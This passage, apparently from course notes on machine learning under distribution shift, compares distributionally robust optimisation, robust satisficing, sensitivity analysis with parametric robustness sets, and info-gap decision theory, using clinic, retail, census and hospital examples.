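However, the designer in this experiment knew the form of the shift as well as its size, and DRO beat ERM because its set matched both. For this loss, DRO over an unrestricted type-1 Wasserstein ball makes the same decision as ERM. Li and colleagues therefore used a set that contains only normal distributions with a different mean and the same variances and correlation. They also generated every target distribution by changing only the mean.

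Knowing the direction but not the size can favour robust satisficing. The user guesses a size, and each method gets a setting based on the hypothetical target at that distance. For DRO this is the radius that just reaches the hypothetical target, and for robust satisficing it is the ERM model's loss there. The penalty for DRO is at least as large, apart from sampling error, since its ball also contains worse distributions at the same distance. The shift term is smaller for robust satisficing if

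$$\frac{\text{guessed distance}}{\text{true distance}}\ \le\ 1 - \frac{k_\tau}{L}.$$

If $k_\tau$ is 60% of $L$, for example, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is at most 40% of the true distance. If the guess is at least as large as the true distance, DRO has no shift term but still has the larger penalty, and we can't tell from the theory which total is lower.

In the shop experiment with a known direction, the true shift had a size of 16, and the guesses of its size ranged from a third of that to four times as much. When demand for the second product rose and the guess was much too small, DRO and robust satisficing both beat ERM, and robust satisficing could beat DRO. When demand for the first product rose instead, larger guesses made robust satisficing much worse than ERM, and very large ones also made DRO worse. This happened even though the user knew which product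 would sell more, because each method turns the known direction into a single number, the radius or the acceptable loss, and then guards against shifts in every direction. A set that contained only shifts in the known direction would use that knowledge better.

A larger test involved ten stores that order stock in advance and can later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Average demand rose slightly from 20 per store. When advance orders cost 5 per unit and the user overestimated the shift, DRO led to such large orders that it did substantially worse than both ERM and robust satisficing. When advance orders cost 20 per unit, DRO could do better than robust satisficing. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on prices as well as on what the user knows about the shift.

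These results support the reply that partial knowledge helps, but in both experiments the researchers supplied that knowledge. Someone with only source data cannot determine the size or the direction, and getting either wrong can hurt performance.

### Sets built from earlier shifts

A designer who has data from several places or years can measure how the data differ and build the set from those differences. Namkoong calls this approach inductive, as opposed to starting from a mathematically convenient set and deducing a method from it.

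His talk describes two attempts with census data. In the first, the researchers trained a model to predict income using data on people under 25, then applied it to older people. They let the adversary change only the inputs whose distributions differed most between the age groups. In the second, they trained a model to predict public health insurance using data from Nebraska, then applied it to Louisiana. The relation between income and insurance differed most between the states, so they tried sets that allowed changes in the label together with a few chosen inputs. In both cases, performance varied a lot with the variables they selected.

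This is evidence that the contents of the set matter, which the large comparisons of standard DRO methods had left in doubt. But it also shows a difficulty for anyone who has to choose the variables in advance, because finding out that the relation between income and insurance changed most between the two states requires insurance data from Louisiana. Someone with enough of those data could train on them directly. A fairer test would choose the variables from differences among other states before looking at Louisiana.

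A developer can also use earlier shifts to set the radius. Suppose they measure the distance from the source hospital to each of 19 others and use the largest as the radius. If the next hospital comes from the same population as those 19, each of these 20 hospitals is equally likely to be the farthest from the source, so the chance that the next one falls outside the ball is at most 1 in 20. With three hospitals instead of 19, the chance can be as high as 1 in 4.

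This radius depends on how much the hospitals differ, so the number of separate places matters more than the number of records. *Week 2* discusses a sepsis score that the company Epic developed from 400,000 patients in three health systems and that hundreds of US hospitals later used. A subsequent outside evaluation found that the score missed 67% of sepsis patients. With 400,000 patients, sampling error is tiny, but three health systems give only three pairs to compare, which is very little evidence about how different the next system might be.

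With this approach, the designer assumes that future shifts will resemble past ones. The designer can test this by leaving out one hospital at a time, building the set from the others and checking whether it contains the omitted hospital's distribution. The test can't show whether the set covers a change with no precedent, such as the online retailer's first "buy one, get two free" offer.

### Reporting the shift at which a model fails

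In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst decides what counts as failure and then works out how large a shift would cause it, so nobody has to choose a radius before seeing the results. Suppose the clinic can tolerate an error of up to 12%. The model with errors of 5% and 30% exceeds this limit when more than 28% of patients are rural, and the model with errors of 8% and 15% does so when more than 57% are. The clinic's managers can compare these figures with the rural shares at nearby practices.

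Namkoong uses the bounded-ratio set to check scientific findings. He finds the subpopulation of a given size in which an effect is weakest, then reduces the size until the finding no longer holds. In his example, a finding fails in a subpopulation containing 80% of the study's participants. This corresponds to a density ratio of only 1.25, so the finding could fail in a new population even if no kind of person is more than 1.25 times as common there as in the study. A finding that held in every subpopulation of 10% or more would be much safer to apply elsewhere.

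As with DRO, reweighting individuals can produce populations that would never occur. Thams and colleagues address this by describing the shift with a few meaningful numbers, such as the changes in log-odds already mentioned for laboratory tests. They call the result a parametric robustness set. In the testing example, $A$ is a patient's age, $Y$ is 1 if the patient is ill, and $O$ is 1 if a doctor orders a test. The shifted distribution changes the log-odds of a test by $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and $\delta_1$ for ill ones:

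$$\Pr_\delta(O = 1 \mid A, Y) = \sigma\big(\eta(A,Y) + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y\big),$$

where $\eta$ gives the original log-odds and $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Ages, disease rates and the relation between illness and test results all stay the same. The set contains every such shift with $\|\delta\| \le \lambda$.

In a simulation, doctors tested 27% of healthy patients and 73% of ill ones. Lowering the log-odds of testing by 2 in both groups reduces these rates to 5% and 27%, and raising them by 2 gives 73% and 95%. The loss of a model that used the tests fell slightly when testing became a little more common, then rose when testing increased further. Reducing testing raised the loss more than increasing it did. A doctor can judge whether these testing rates are realistic much more easily than whether a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.3 is.

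Finding the most harmful shift is a difficult search if several variables can change, and estimates based on reweighting become very noisy when the weights are large. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the source by

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + g^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

and estimate $g$ and $H$ from source data alone. For a uniform change in testing, $g$ is the average covariance between the loss and the decision to test among patients of the same age and disease status. If the model does worse on tested patients than on similar untested ones, $g$ is positive and more testing raises the loss. A fast standard algorithm can find the worst $\delta$ for this approximation.

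They applied the method to a model that predicts gender from artificial images of faces. The shifts adjusted 31 log-odds to change how often attributes such as baldness and lipstick went together with age and gender. With $\lambda = 2$, the shifts the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. In one of them, the share of older women who were bald rose from 4.7% to 10.9%, and the share of young men who were bald fell from 37.8% to 21.4%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much. With $\lambda = 8$, the average drop was 23 percentage points.

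The paper fixes $\lambda$ and reports the loss, but a user could instead vary $\lambda$ to find where the loss becomes unacceptable. A user who needs 80% accuracy would conclude that the model fails at some $\lambda$ between 2 and 8. If the shift is spread evenly over the 31 log-odds, a $\lambda$ of 2 would move an attribute from 50% to 59%, and a $\lambda$ of 8 would move it to 81%. The user can then ask whether changes of that size are likely.

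The answer may be too optimistic, because the approximation gets worse as shifts grow and the search may miss a smaller shift that is just as harmful. Thams and colleagues also warn that the result can mislead if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. For example, their method can vary how often attributes occur together, but it can't represent a new camera that changes how every face looks. Sensitivity analysis computes the radius of the set, but someone still has to choose its shape.

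### How far is far enough?

A breaking point is only useful if someone can judge whether a shift that large is likely. In *Robustness* (2008), which considers decision-makers who distrust their own model, the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent ask how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the original model with the worst-case one. This detection-error probability averages the chance of choosing the worst-case model when the original is true and the chance of the opposite mistake. If it is high, past data can't rule out the worst case, and the decision-maker has reason to guard against it.

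For $n$ independent blood-pressure readings with a standard deviation of 1 and a shift of $m$ in the mean, the detection-error probability is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 100 readings, a shift of 0.26 gives a probability of 10%, and the monitor recalibration of 0.5 gives 0.6%. If 10% is the cutoff, the set would include the first shift and exclude the recalibration.

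That makes sense if the worry is that the model was wrong all along, because 100 readings would probably have revealed an error of 0.5. The same reasoning fails for a recalibration next year, because having 10,000 readings reduces the largest shift in the set to 0.026 without making the recalibration any smaller. The standard gives the radius a meaning decision-makers can understand, but like other statistical calibrations, it applies to doubts about the past.

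A dispute over info-gap decision theory concerns a deeper difficulty. Yakov Ben-Haim developed the theory in *Information-Gap Decision Theory* (2001) for decisions under severe uncertainty, where nobody can assign credible probabilities. The analyst starts from a best estimate $\tilde u$ and surrounds it with sets $\mathcal{U}(h, \tilde u)$ that grow with $h$. The robustness of a decision $\theta$ is the largest $h$ at which its worst loss is still acceptable:

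$$\hat h(\theta) = \max\Big\{ h \ge 0 : \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}(h,\tilde u)} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, u) \le \text{acceptable loss} \Big\}.$$

The theory ranks decisions by this breaking point. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers, Moshe Sniedovich objects that the theory measures robustness only around the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little more than a guess, and a decision that tolerates small errors around a bad guess may do badly near the truth.

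The clinic's models show how this can go wrong. Suppose the estimate is 10% rural patients and the acceptable error is 12%. The model with errors of 5% and 30% is acceptable up to a rural share of 28%, which is 18 points above the estimate. The model with errors of 20% and 5% already fails at 10%, so it has no robustness by this measure. Yet it is acceptable from about 53% to 100%, a range of 47 points, compared with 28 for the first model. If the estimate of 10% is a pure guess, there is little reason to prefer the first model.

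Ben-Haim replies that the theory doesn't assume the estimate is good. The sets can grow without limit, so the analyst never has to specify a largest error or a worst case. A decision-maker can learn from the analysis how wrong the estimate can be before each decision fails, without knowing how wrong it actually is.

This answers the complaint that the analyst has secretly fixed a radius. It doesn't fully answer Sniedovich's objection, because a decision that tolerates larger errors is better only if small errors are more plausible than large ones, or if the sets grow in the directions that matter. To judge whether either condition holds, the decision-maker needs some idea of how the truth relates to the estimate.

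Under distribution shift, the source data can describe the old population very accurately and still be a poor estimate of the target. If a clinic gains a few rural patients each year, the shift grows gradually, and a breaking point of 28% gives the clinic time to retrain the model. If the clinic is about to open a branch in another country, its current patient mix is a weak guide to the new one, and it would learn more from a sample of patients there than from a larger breaking point.
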